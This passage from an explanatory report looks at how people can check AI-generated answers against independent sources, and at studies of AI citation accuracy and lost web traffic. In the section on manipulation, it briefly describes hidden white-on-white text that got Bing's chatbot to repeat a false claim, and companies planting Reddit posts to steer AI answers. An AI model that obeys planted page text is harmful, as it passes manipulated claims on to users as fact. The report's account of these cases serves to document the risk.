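# Keeping independent, human-checkable sources of knowledge available when people get their information from AI

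## What would it take to check an AI answer without relying on the AI?

Millions of people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT questions they would once have looked up on a web page or in an encyclopedia or newspaper. Others read Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above the search results with links to some of the pages behind it. Many of these AI answers are right, but some are wrong and look just like the right ones. A person who doubts an answer can ask the same system again, but that does little to settle the doubt. They can also check a source that the AI company neither wrote nor controls, such as a statute, a table of data, an encyclopedia article or an old copy of a web page. Libraries, archives and volunteer projects keep much of this material, and a growing number of them argue that it will not stay available without deliberate effort.

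### Where an AI answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, and knowledge reaches its answers by two routes. One is training, in which a computer processes a very large body of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts well which words follow which. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, calls the result parametric knowledge, which a user can draw out by asking questions. The model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, but it does not store pages as a library stores books. If a thousand pages each changed the same parameters slightly, no single page can be named as the source of an answer.

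The other route is retrieval. When someone asks a question, the system searches the web or a database, fetches some documents and gives their text to the model along with the question. This is the only route that lets the system link to a source, because it has a record of what it fetched.

The page an AI links to may not be the source of the sentence it accompanies. A model that retrieves pages can still draw on its training, so it can write something it learned there and attach a retrieved page to it. Marchal and colleagues add that how current models weigh conflicting documents remains largely opaque. Researchers can estimate which training texts most influenced an output, but the methods are new and may not scale to the largest models. Even a perfect method would require access to the model and its training data, which for most commercial systems means getting the company's permission.

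### Sources, and what makes them checkable

A reader can check an AI answer against a primary source, meaning the original record of a fact. Libero's *Wikipedia e Internet Archive a rischio*, an Italian retelling of an article in the magazine The Walrus, mentions that AI Overview gave some users the wrong time for sunset. The primary source for that question is the table that an observatory computes for each place and date. For other questions, it might be a law, a court ruling, a dataset, a scientific paper or a first-hand report.

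A reference work, such as Wikipedia, is an edited work that summarises what sources say and names them. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Wikipedia's rules require editors to base every statement on reliable published sources and forbid them from adding unpublished analysis of their own, so readers should always be able to trace an article's statements to sources outside Wikipedia. A web archive is a collection of dated copies of web pages, called captures. The largest public one is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit. The Week's *The Internet Archive is in danger* explains that the Archive sends out crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically) and lets anyone look up the copies for free. Provenance is the record of where a document came from, who made it and how it has changed.

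An independent source is one that the AI company doesn't write or control, and that isn't based on AI answers. If a blogger copies a sunset time from a chatbot, the post will seem to confirm the chatbot's answer even if the time is wrong. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, isn't an independent check on xAI's chatbot because xAI's own model writes the claims and picks the sources, though a page it cites might be.

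Whether people can check a source does not depend on whether a person wrote it. A computer produced every figure in the observatory's table, but a person can still check them by reading the published method, redoing the sum or standing on a hill and watching. When a columnist quotes a minister's private remark, the writing is entirely human, but no reader can check it. Marchal and colleagues likewise point out that a label marking content as AI-made does not show that the content is untrustworthy, and that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Human authorship was once a rough signal of trustworthiness because plausible prose took effort to write. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that AI has made plausible scientific texts easy to produce while reliable checking remains comparatively hard, and that scientists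 should therefore design texts for checking as deliberately as for reading.

### Five conditions for a check

A person who wants to test an AI answer by a route outside the AI company's control needs five things at once:

1. Existence: there is a source for the claim.
2. Access: the reader can get at it.
3. Integrity: nobody has altered it, or the changes are on record.
4. Pointing: the answer leads to the passage that bears on the claim.
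5. Looking: somebody outside the AI company reads that passage.

A check fails if any one of the five conditions is missing, however well the others are met. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others (surely an oversimplification), a check would succeed about a third of the time.

Suppose AI Overview gives someone in Portland, Maine, a sunset time that is half an hour late. If the time came from training alone, there may be no document behind it, but the reader can check it against any observatory's table. A letter in an archive or a court ruling has no such substitute. In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that AI tools produce believable references to archival and legal records that do not exist, according to Library Learning Space (2026). A reader who searches for such a record and finds nothing cannot easily tell whether it was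 invented or is real but not yet catalogued. *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?* (Jinio and Lastimosa, 2026) examines how library staff describe and handle AI-related cases of this sort, but its 19 comments cannot show how common such cases are.

Readers lose access to the table if the observatory takes down its site or puts it behind a paywall. A web archive is the usual remedy. In the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, recalls a senior researcher at The New York Times thanking him for material that the newspaper could not find in its own archives. Graham is an interested party, but his anecdote is telling because the Times blocks the Wayback Machine's crawlers.

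Integrity, meaning that a copy is unchanged, is easier to overlook. If the observatory corrects a mistake in the table on Friday and the AI answer disagrees with the table on Saturday, the walker cannot tell whether the AI system misread the page or accurately repeated the old version. A dated capture would settle it if the archive can show that its copy is unchanged, for instance with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer in Schneier on Security, uses the word more broadly, to include whether data were accurate and complete when collected. Readers of that essay objected that integrity is not enough without authenticity, and they have a point. An unchanged copy of a forged table is still a forgery, so the copy also needs a record of where the table came from.

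A citation also has to point to a page that supports the claim. Suppose an AI answers a question about sunset in Portland, Maine, in early October and links to an observatory's table for Portland, Oregon, where the sun sets roughly half an hour later by the clock. The page is real, open and unaltered, but it covers the wrong city. A link to the observatory's home page would be less misleading but about as useless. Researchers call the match between a claim and its cited page "citation support" and measure it separately from accuracy.

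People may not check an answer even when they can. The walker who finds the gate locked learns that the time was wrong, but the next person to ask may get the same wrong time. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) describes how, because a model's knowledge stays inside it, every user has to start checking from scratch. Not every reader needs to check if the few who do leave a record, as on Wikipedia, where one editor can correct a wrong figure for everybody and the page history shows the change.

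### The proposals, by the condition they serve

Some proposals address several of these conditions. In *The AI-Powered Web Is Eating Itself*, Mann wants AI companies to attach machine-readable proof of origin to each citation, submit to accredited outside auditors, compensate creators once the value taken passes a legal threshold, and pay a fixed share of revenue into a fund for open resources. Marchal and colleagues suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that libraries, universities and heritage bodies would maintain. The table groups the main types of proposal.

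| Family | What it would do | Conditions it mainly serves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives | Keep dated copies of pages and records | Access, integrity | Wayback Machine; the sanctuaries of Marchal and colleagues |
| Reference works | Summarise sources under public rules and name them | Access, looking | Wikipedia |
| Source display | Show which passage supports which claim | Pointing | Proof of origin in each citation (Mann) |
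| Auditing | Let outsiders test AI answers and company figures | Looking | Accredited auditors |
| Legal duties | Oblige publishers to deposit copies, and AI companies to disclose or compensate | Existence, access, pointing | Legal deposit in national libraries |
| Funding | Pay the organisations that maintain sources | Existence, access | A levy on AI revenue |

In the auditing row, Mann's auditors would verify company figures on whether users stop at the summary or click through to the source. This would measure how often users look at sources, but not whether the answers are right. Checking that requires someone to compare the answers with the sources.

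### Who has called for action

*It's the End of the Web as We Know It*, by Judith Donath and Bruce Schneier (Schneier on Security, 2024), is an early statement of the problem. It starts from publishing, which connects writers with an audience. Somebody who asks a search engine how to fix a headlight gets links to people who explain it. A chatbot gives the instructions itself, so those people lose readers and income. Donath and Schneier give most weight to the lost readers, because much good writing comes from a wish to reach somebody. They therefore doubt that paying publishers for AI use would help much, and they expect writers to retreat into small closed groups. They ask search engines to keep connecting readers with creators, platforms to pay human moderators and enforce copyright for a reasonable time, and AI developers to protect the web out of self-interest.

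They also worry about manipulation. The computer scientist Mark Riedl once put a line on his website, in white text on a white background, telling Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert, and for a while Bing's chatbot did. Anyone who opened the page to check would have found it real, accessible and unaltered, but would not have seen the sentence behind the chatbot's claim. Later findings support this concern. Libero reports, again at second hand, that the news site 404 Media found companies planting posts on Reddit to steer AI answers. The essay's larger forecast, that the web will cease to exist in any useful form, is argued but not backed by measurements.

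*Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) sets out five open questions. Its 24 signatories came out of a workshop organised by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and include people from the Wikimedia Foundation, Europeana, Mozilla and Hugging Face. The first question is how to prevent an undersupply of open knowledge when closed chatbots meet people's needs, since fewer visitors to a forum probably means fewer contributors. The second is how to stop the open web from closing, given that the tools site owners use against AI crawlers are crude and also block archives and researchers. The third is what standards, licences and laws are needed, so that a site can at least tell an AI crawler from a search engine's or an archive's. The fourth is how AI-written text will affect open collections, because it looks finished but takes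 long to check, which is hardest on small communities such as minority-language encyclopedias. The fifth is who should bear the infrastructure costs and environmental impact, now that crawlers account for 65 per cent of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic. All five questions concern the supply and upkeep of sources, and none covers whether an AI answer points to the right passage or who would check that.

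The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* recommends that libraries keep predictable, non-personalised ways of searching, such as browsing by subject or date, alongside any AI feature. It also recommends that they require vendors to offer equivalents without AI or else document the limitation, and that staff teach people to verify AI claims. The association's Council passed the guidance on 28 June 2026 by 114 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to American Libraries' *Council II* (2026). How far libraries can follow these recommendations depends largely on what vendors will sell. Murray's *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the Library of Congress, presents a similar call for libraries, archives and museums to keep digital collections verifiable from creation to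 access.

In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) warn of a "dark commons", open knowledge that feeds AI systems but that readers no longer see. They point out that Wikipedia's rule of verifiability works only while the journalism and research it cites remain accessible. They want Wikimedia to help build and govern AI interfaces by 2030, and they reject both closing off access and trusting that openness will bring benefits.

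Techzine's *Wikimedia calls on AI companies to use paid API* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation asks AI companies to cite its content clearly and pay for it through its commercial service. According to The Decoder's *Wikipedia calls for fair licensing as AI companies rely on its content*, one of the Foundation's reasons is that AI can summarise but cannot research or verify facts on its own. That reason is weaker now that deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations, compare sources with one another. The better argument is that the system making this comparison is the same one the reader doubts.

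### What people gain from AI answers

Few people opened an observatory's table to learn when the sun sets, and fewer read statutes or medical papers. Someone who would never have opened the source loses nothing by getting an AI answer and may gain a good deal. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent that helps a patient or client understand an expert's jargon and suggests questions to ask. Noroozian and colleagues acknowledge that AI can translate open collections and improve their catalogues. The American Library Association accepts AI drafts of plain-language summaries and image descriptions, with qualified people reviewing the important ones. Tarkowski and Valdelli, who have every reason to defend Wikipedia, call the demand for effortless knowledge "legitimate and universal" and say that Wikipedia sacrificed accessibility to protect its quality.

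How much this counts against a proposal depends on what such readers would lose. A rule that made AI answers scarcer or slower would be a real loss to them, for the sake of a check that most of them would never make. They lose little if an archive or a subject catalogue stays open beside the AI answer, although somebody has to pay for it, and the occasional reader who does look may catch an error on behalf of the others. Showing more evidence inside the answer carries a risk. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people given complex explanations either ignored them or trusted the system more simply because an explanation was there. A link that readers never open could plausibly make them trust a wrong sunset time in the same way.

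## Are AI answers reducing the supply of independent sources?

People write and correct sources partly because other people read them. The worry is that AI answers reduce that readership by saving people a visit to the original page. A volunteer site with fewer visitors recruits fewer editors and donors, and a commercial site sells fewer advertisements and subscriptions. Both then publish less new material and correct fewer old mistakes. Later AI answers are then based on poorer sources, and people have poorer sources to check them against.

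Researchers have measured the loss of visits several times, once in a randomised experiment. The main evidence on contributions comes from two forums, Stack Overflow and Reddit, and it points in opposite directions. None of these studies measures how many articles were never written, which is the loss that would eventually affect a reader who doubts an AI answer and wants to check it.

### Search visits to Wikipedia

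Wikipedia is convenient for studying this question because it publishes traffic figures for each article and has the same articles in many languages. In May 2024 Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States, which affected many readers of English Wikipedia and far fewer readers of the German and French editions. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared each article's monthly visits from search engines in English and in the other language, before and after the launch. If an article on volcanoes lost 10% of its search visits in English and 5% in German, they would attribute the extra loss in English to the Overviews. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if traffic to the two editions would have moved in parallel without the launch.

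In the version of October 2026, English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to German articles and 4.82% relative to French ones. Each comparison covers about half a million articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that this amounts to roughly 100 million fewer search visits a month. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis with a false launch date of March 2024, which is reassuring. A comparison with Japanese articles, however, gave a loss of 16.5%. They treat that figure as evidence that visits fell, but not of how much, because the Japanese edition has a very different audience and they had to stop the comparison in August 2024, when Overviews reached Japan. Still, the size of the loss is quite uncertain, since the estimate roughly triples depending on the comparison language.

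The first version of the paper, from February 2026, estimated the loss at about 15%, a figure other researchers still cite. Unlike the later version, it counted all page views instead of visits from search and measured the loss in views per article instead of per cent. It also used different comparison languages (Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese) and a different start date, 22 March 2024, when Google began testing Overviews on some US searches.

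That last choice probably explains most of the gap. In the first sample, the average English article fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a drop of 242 views or 17%. Articles in the other four languages fell from about 153 views to 133, a drop of 14% but only about 20 views. Subtracting 20 from 242 gives an apparent loss from the Overviews of about 220 views a day per English article, or 15%. Comparing the percentages instead gives a loss of only about 4% relative to the other languages. Counting only search visits rather than all views cannot explain the smaller figure, because an effect that works through search should look larger in search visits alone.

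*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals (visits that arrive through a link on another site) as the measure. Referrals do leave out people who read Wikipedia's facts in the AI Overview and don't visit the site. That would be a serious omission in measuring whether Wikipedia's knowledge reaches people. But visits are close to the right measure for the supply of sources, because nobody can correct an article without going to Wikipedia.

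### A randomised test of AI Overviews

A comparison between languages can always be affected by something else that happened to English Wikipedia in the same months. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by assigning people at random. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and had them use a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

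Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, about 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose extension had hidden it. The share of searches that ended without any such click was 72% with the Overview, a third higher than the 54% without it. When Google had no Overview to show, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. People with Overviews did not search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. A June 2026 revision changed the figures slightly, putting the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5%, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

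Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page. When an Overview appeared lower, people clicked as often as they did without one. But Google chooses the position and may well put Overviews at the top for the questions that a summary answers best, so moving them down might not bring back all the clicks.

One study finds a loss of 38% and the other a loss of 5%, mostly because they average over different groups. The 38% applies to searches that produced an Overview. Averaged over all searches in the experiment, including the 58% without an Overview, the loss is about 16%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's average also includes readers outside the United States, whom the US launch did not affect. If two in five of English Wikipedia's search visits came from the United States (a guess), a 16% loss among those visits would be a loss of about 6% overall.

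Other differences between the studies could make Wikipedia's loss either smaller or larger. Audits from 2025 found Overviews on only about 18% of Google searches, so the Wikipedia study covers a period when people saw fewer of them. But a summary can replace the kind of facts an encyclopedia provides, so Wikipedia may lose more per Overview than the average website. The two results are loosely consistent, and the experiment gives some reason to expect Wikipedia's loss to grow as Google shows Overviews for more questions.

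Several companies that sell search data have published estimates of larger losses. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs estimated 58% fewer clicks for the top-ranked page, and that Seer Interactive estimated a 61% fall in the click rate on searches with Overviews. Neither company used random assignment. Overviews tend to appear for different kinds of questions, some of which would have led to few clicks anyway, so the experiment gives a better estimate of the effect.

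The visits that Overviews prevented seem to have been ordinary ones. Google's executives have argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, and sites would have lost little of value if Overviews had mainly removed visits from people who would have glanced at a page and left. Agarwal and Sen tested this in their revision, PPC Land reports, and found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people went straight back to Google, how often they left within ten seconds or how long they stayed.

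The participants did not miss the Overviews much either. More than 95% noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed, and people without Overviews were as satisfied with Google as people with them. This weakens the claim that readers gain a lot from Overviews, although two weeks is a short time and satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people learned something true. The AI Mode group was much less satisfied and also clicked less, at 0.36 outside clicks per search against 0.53 for ordinary Google. Agarwal and Sen treat the figures for this group as exploratory because so many of its members uninstalled the extension or found a way round it.

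### Visits that come through ChatGPT

A chatbot can send visitors to a website, but it can also replace searches that would have brought visitors there. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied both effects using records of web use on US desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025.

Shi and colleagues found a visit to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, against 31.1% of Google searches. Over the ten months, 74% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a detectable link from it. The 5.4% and 31.1% figures are not quite comparable, because a ChatGPT session may be spent on a task, such as rewriting a letter, that would never have led to a website. The gap therefore doesn't measure how many visits ChatGPT took away. The researchers could not see what people typed, so they instead compared sessions that took place amid similar browsing,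 for instance among academic sites, and the gap barely changed.

Reference sites get a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, by 13 percentage points, while sites that depend on advertising get a share that is 27.5 points smaller. But ChatGPT sends far fewer visits, about 168,000 in the data compared with 31 million from Google. An encyclopedia could get a large share of ChatGPT's referrals and still lose readers overall if people searched less.

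It is harder to tell whether people who use ChatGPT search the web less. Households that started using it searched more for the first four weeks, then less, and after about five months they searched about 39% less than before. But ChatGPT may not have caused the drop, because households chose when to start, and a new job, for example, could lead someone both to start using ChatGPT and to change how much they search. Shi and colleagues had a better test after 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. They compared households that gained access that day with households that used Gemini, Google's chatbot. ChatGPT use rose, but there was no detectable overall change in conventional searches. Only households that had previously searched little cut back, by about 36%.

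These data stop in July 2025. According to Shi and colleagues, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, not counting requests answered without a web search. The share of sessions that led to a visit had been rising, from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%. If that share has stayed anywhere near its peak, a much larger part of all searching now happens where few people click through.

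### Why Wikimedia gives no figure for its loss

In November 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began a series of posts on its traffic. It reports that human readership is falling, mainly because fewer people arrive from search engines. People in its user research named search summaries and chatbots as key reasons for visiting less. The Foundation declines to say how much readership has fallen.

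Wikipedia's human readership is hard to measure because many of the crawlers that copy the site disguise themselves as human readers. The Wikimedia Foundation keeps changing its methods to catch them, and made large improvements in March 2025 and late June 2026. Each time, it began to count as automated some views that it would earlier have counted as human, so the human count dropped even if no readers had left. The Foundation cannot recalculate counts more than 90 days old with the new method, because it regularly deletes its detailed logs for privacy reasons.

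News reports often quote an 8% fall in human page views, from an update the Foundation published in October 2025. That figure compares months before and after the March 2025 change, a kind of year-on-year comparison the Foundation now avoids. It may be too high, because better detection of crawlers lowers the later count, or too low, because disguised crawlers that still get through raise that count. The 8% is good evidence that readership was falling, but an unreliable measure of the rate. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's 5% figure measures only the effect of one Google feature on visits from search, so the two numbers do not confirm each other.

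The Foundation promises more detailed data by traffic source, device and project in later posts. On 23 November, Diff's *Tech News 2026* (2026), a weekly bulletin on the Wikimedia movement's blog, mentioned only the first post. According to that post, the risk is greatest for visits from phone browsers, which most human readers use and where a larger share of visits comes from search than on other devices. Views in Wikipedia's own app have held comparatively steady.

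Smaller languages may have lost a larger share of their page views than English. Diff's *What India still reads* (2026), a contributor's tally of public figures for 29 Indian-language editions, puts their human page views in October 2026 at 46% of the 2019 level, compared with 82% for English. He notes that the fall began around August 2024, when Google launched Overviews in India, but that better bot detection explains part of it, and nobody can tell how much.

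The Hindi articles in Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's first sample averaged 38% fewer views between late March and mid-August 2024 than in the previous five months, before AI Overviews reached India. Some decline was expected because the sample was chosen from articles that had been popular earlier, but English articles chosen the same way fell by only 17%. Something besides AI Overviews was already reducing Hindi views, perhaps less bot traffic, the news cycle or chatbots. If much of the loss was real readers, it matters more than the same percentage loss would in English, because a small edition has few editors to lose.

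### From readers to contributors

Losing readers harms the supply of sources only if contributors leave as well. The Wikimedia Foundation says that fewer visits mean fewer new editors and donors, which is plausible, but its post gives no figures for either. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite older research in which a larger audience gave Wikipedia's contributors more reason to write, but they did not measure editing themselves.

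Losing visits affects a commercial publisher more directly, since each visit is a chance to show advertisements. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site that relied on advertising and lost as many visits as English Wikipedia would lose between 11 and 37 million dollars a year. The range is wide because advertising prices vary so much. The estimate also assumes that each lost visit would have been one page view.

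The best-known evidence on contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies of the site. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found 25% fewer questions within six months of ChatGPT's release. Burtch, Lee and Chen found a decline on Stack Overflow but no comparable one on Reddit, and attributed the difference to stronger social ties among Reddit's users.

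These studies describe the first version of ChatGPT, which answered from training alone and gave no links. Though dated, they remain the clearest example of people ceasing to contribute because an AI system met their need. A count of questions does not show how much knowledge was lost, because it does not separate repeated questions from new ones. The questions ChatGPT could answer from its training had often been answered in public already, so losing another repeat does little harm. The greater harm would be losing questions about software too new to be in any model's training data.

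Zhang and colleagues then studied Reddit after the arrival of AI Overviews and found more activity. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in ordinary search results but keeps them out of Overviews, so the study uses them to estimate what would have happened without Overviews. It follows about 105,000 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. After Overviews spread beyond the United States in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%.

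Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of content involved. A summary is enough for someone who wants to know the capital of France, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may open a cited Reddit thread and join in. Consistent with this, the gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built on experience and opinion as in those built on facts. In August 2025, Google launched AI Mode worldwide, which lets people ask follow-up questions on the search page. The extra gain in comments for the experience-based communities then disappeared, and their extra gain in commenters shrank by 59%. Both kinds of community kept part of the overall gain, but search seems to bring Reddit fewer new participants when people can continue the conversation on the search page.

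The study is a counterexample to the idea that AI answers necessarily reduce activity on the sites they draw on, and it is a better test than a before-and-after comparison. But adult communities on Reddit mostly share pictures and clips, so they may be a poor stand-in for a forum on tax law. The counts also don't separate sincere comments from planted ones. Companies have reason to plant comments in the general communities, where an AI Overview might repeat them, but not in the adult ones, and this would produce the same pattern as a rise in genuine discussion.

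Zhang and colleagues found no clear result for new posts. They treat posts as supply and comments as a sign of demand, but answers on a question-and-answer forum are usually comments, so a rise in comments may well mean more knowledge on the page. It is more doubtful that a stranger's account of living in Paris helps anyone check an AI answer, and more comments on Reddit do little to replace an encyclopedia article or a local newspaper's court report.

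### How a small loss could grow

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the full loop, in which AI answers weaken the sources they depend on, but do not estimate it. A simple model shows what determines whether AI answers reduce the supply of independent sources.

Take a reference work with K articles that are up to date. Each year a fixed fraction d of them goes out of date, and volunteers write or repair C articles. The number of good articles stops changing when the repairs equal the losses, C = dK. Suppose that contributions depend on visits V according to C = cV^e, where c is a constant and e measures how strongly volunteers respond to readers. If e is 1, then 10% fewer visits mean 10% less work. If e is 0, volunteers carry on regardless. Finally, suppose that AI answers replace a share s of all visits. In the long run the number of good articles then settles at

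(1 − s)^e

times its old level. With s at 5%, roughly the Wikipedia estimate, and e at 1, the work ends up with 5% fewer good articles. With e at one half it loses about 2.5%. Neither would be a catastrophe.

The loss grows if readers also respond to quality, because a work with fewer good articles attracts fewer visits and so loses more contributors. Suppose visits are proportional to K^f, where f measures that response. The exponent then changes from e to e/(1 − ef). With e at 1 and f at one half, the exponent is 2, and a direct loss of 5% becomes a final loss of about 10%. If every reader behaved like the people who saw an Overview in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI answers would replace 38% of visits and the final loss would be 62%. As ef approaches 1, the decline no longer stops at any level. A modest loss of traffic therefore leads to collapse only when contributors respond strongly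 to readership and readers respond strongly to quality.

None of the traffic studies estimates e or f. There is reason to think e is low for Wikipedia, since someone who has edited every day for years is unlikely to stop because 5% of readers have gone. The effect would come more slowly, as fewer newcomers arrive to replace the editors who leave, and a study covering a year or two could miss it. For a newspaper funded by advertising, e is probably closer to 1.

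The model also holds c fixed, but AI tools could raise it by helping editors find outdated figures or translate articles, so that the same number of volunteers can maintain more pages. It could also fall if volunteers spend their time removing plausible but false text that takes seconds to generate.

The model's least safe assumption is that s stays constant. If AI answers got worse as their sources aged, some people would go back to the sources, s would fall and the decline would slow by itself. But this can happen only if people notice that the answers are worse. They quickly notice a bad recipe or faulty code because it fails. They may never notice an error in the date of a treaty or the dose in an old guideline, so the model's more pessimistic results are most plausible for subjects like these.

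## How often do cited sources support what AI answers say?

A reader who suspects a wrong date or dose in an AI answer can start by opening the link beside it. The link may be dead, because the page was removed or never existed. It may also open a page about something else, or one on the right subject that does not state the claim. The reader will notice a dead link or an irrelevant page within seconds, but has to read a relevant page closely to find that the claim is missing.

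Claims missing from the cited source also seem to be the most common of these failures. Estimates range from about one claim in ten in Google's AI Overviews to more than half of the cited sentences written by some deep research agents. The estimates vary partly because researchers count differently.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

An answer can be right in one half of a sentence and wrong in the other, so auditors split it into claims that each state a single fact. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, show this with an Overview about the 2026 NFL draft, the event at which American football teams pick new players. The Overview gives the dates, the city, two venues, the starting times and the channels. An AI model turned it into 13 claims, including these:

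- The draft takes place in Pittsburgh from 23 to 25 April 2026.
- Rounds 2 and 3 start on Friday at 7 p.m. Eastern time.
- ABC will broadcast the draft.

The model then compares each claim with the pages that the Overview cites. Suppose it cites two pages. The league's own page lists the dates, places and times but no channels, and a local newspaper says that Friday's session starts at 6 p.m. Seven claims about dates, places and times would pass. The model would label the claim about Friday's start time "ambiguous" because the two pages conflict. If only the newspaper gave a time, the label would be "incorrect". The model would label the five claims about channels "omitted", even if every channel is right, because neither page mentions them. The Overview would score 7 out of 13.

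A claim passes as "clear" if a page states it outright and as "vague" if a page supports it only loosely. One Overview said that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony, along with a usual length of three and a half hours. The claim passed as vague, though a stricter auditor might have failed it.

Splitting an Overview into claims also introduces errors. The 13 claims about the draft omit ESPN, the first channel listed in the Overview. Two people checked the 1,379 claims from 100 Overviews and found only 24 faulty ones, but they also found 273 facts that the model had missed, so about one fact in six never gets tested.

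### Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them, and these Overviews contained 98,020 testable claims. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. For 4.1%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with one another. The remaining 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers retrieved.

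One Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, while a cited page said that the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another named AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, though none of its cited pages mentioned this. An unsupported claim can still be true, and AXS may well sell the tickets, but a reader who doubts the claim has to find another source.

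About 42% of the Overviews had no unsupported claims, and unsupported claims were the majority in fewer than 3%. A reader who checks one claim and finds it on the cited page has therefore learned little about the other dozen.

The 11.0% rate of contradicted or missing claims could be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites. If those pages supported every missing claim in the Overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to a floor of about 6.7%. Counting the contradicted claims in those Overviews as supported too would lower it to about 5.3%, but that is too generous, because a supportive video does not remove a contradiction on another cited page.

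Pages that change quickly also raise the share of claims that fail. In the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, fewer than half the claims passed. The researchers often fetched the forecast hours or days after Google had written the Overview, and the temperatures had changed by then. A reader who opens the forecast that evening has the same problem.

The rate may also be too low. Counting vague claims as failures would raise it to 15.4%. The judge, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, may also have passed claims that it should have failed. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with all 60 failures, but they reviewed only 40 of about 87,000 passes. Each 1% of all passes that a careful human would reverse would raise the unsupported rate by almost one percentage point.

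### Credible sources do not guarantee support

Xu and colleagues conclude that Google can't fix the problem of unsupported claims by citing better sources, because source quality and citation support are largely independent. They rated websites on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public judgements of news sites. The cited pages averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results, though the top three links scored slightly higher than the citations.

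Their averages by topic are slightly at odds with this conclusion. The five topics with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the highest-rated sources. But Google may take more care over both sources and claims in subjects such as health, in which case better sources would not themselves produce better-supported claims.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, give stronger evidence that AI answers can faithfully reflect sources that are unsuitable for the question. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of expert question-and-answer sites, to ten AI models with web search and examined 761,495 citations. An AI judge scored how faithfully each citing sentence reflected the cited page. It separately classified the source and the subject, so that a personal blog counted as unsuitable for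 a medical question but might be suitable for a cooking one.

Of all citations, 30.6% misrepresented the cited page, usually by citing it for a claim it did not contain. GPT-5 cited unsuitable kinds of source 8.0% of the time and misrepresented the source in 42.3% of its citations, compared with 30.1% and 12.3% for Claude Haiku. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a reader comparing only the answers would not have seen how much the citations differed. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it faithfully, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs and misrepresented them in 80 to 100% of cases.

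### Dead links and invented ones

A broken link may once have worked, or the model may have made it up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, use the Wayback Machine to tell the two apart. Their program requests each address and classes it as "non-resolving" if the server returns an error or fails to reply. It then searches the Wayback Machine for a capture of that address from any date. If there is one, the page was real and has since disappeared; otherwise, the program counts the address as invented.

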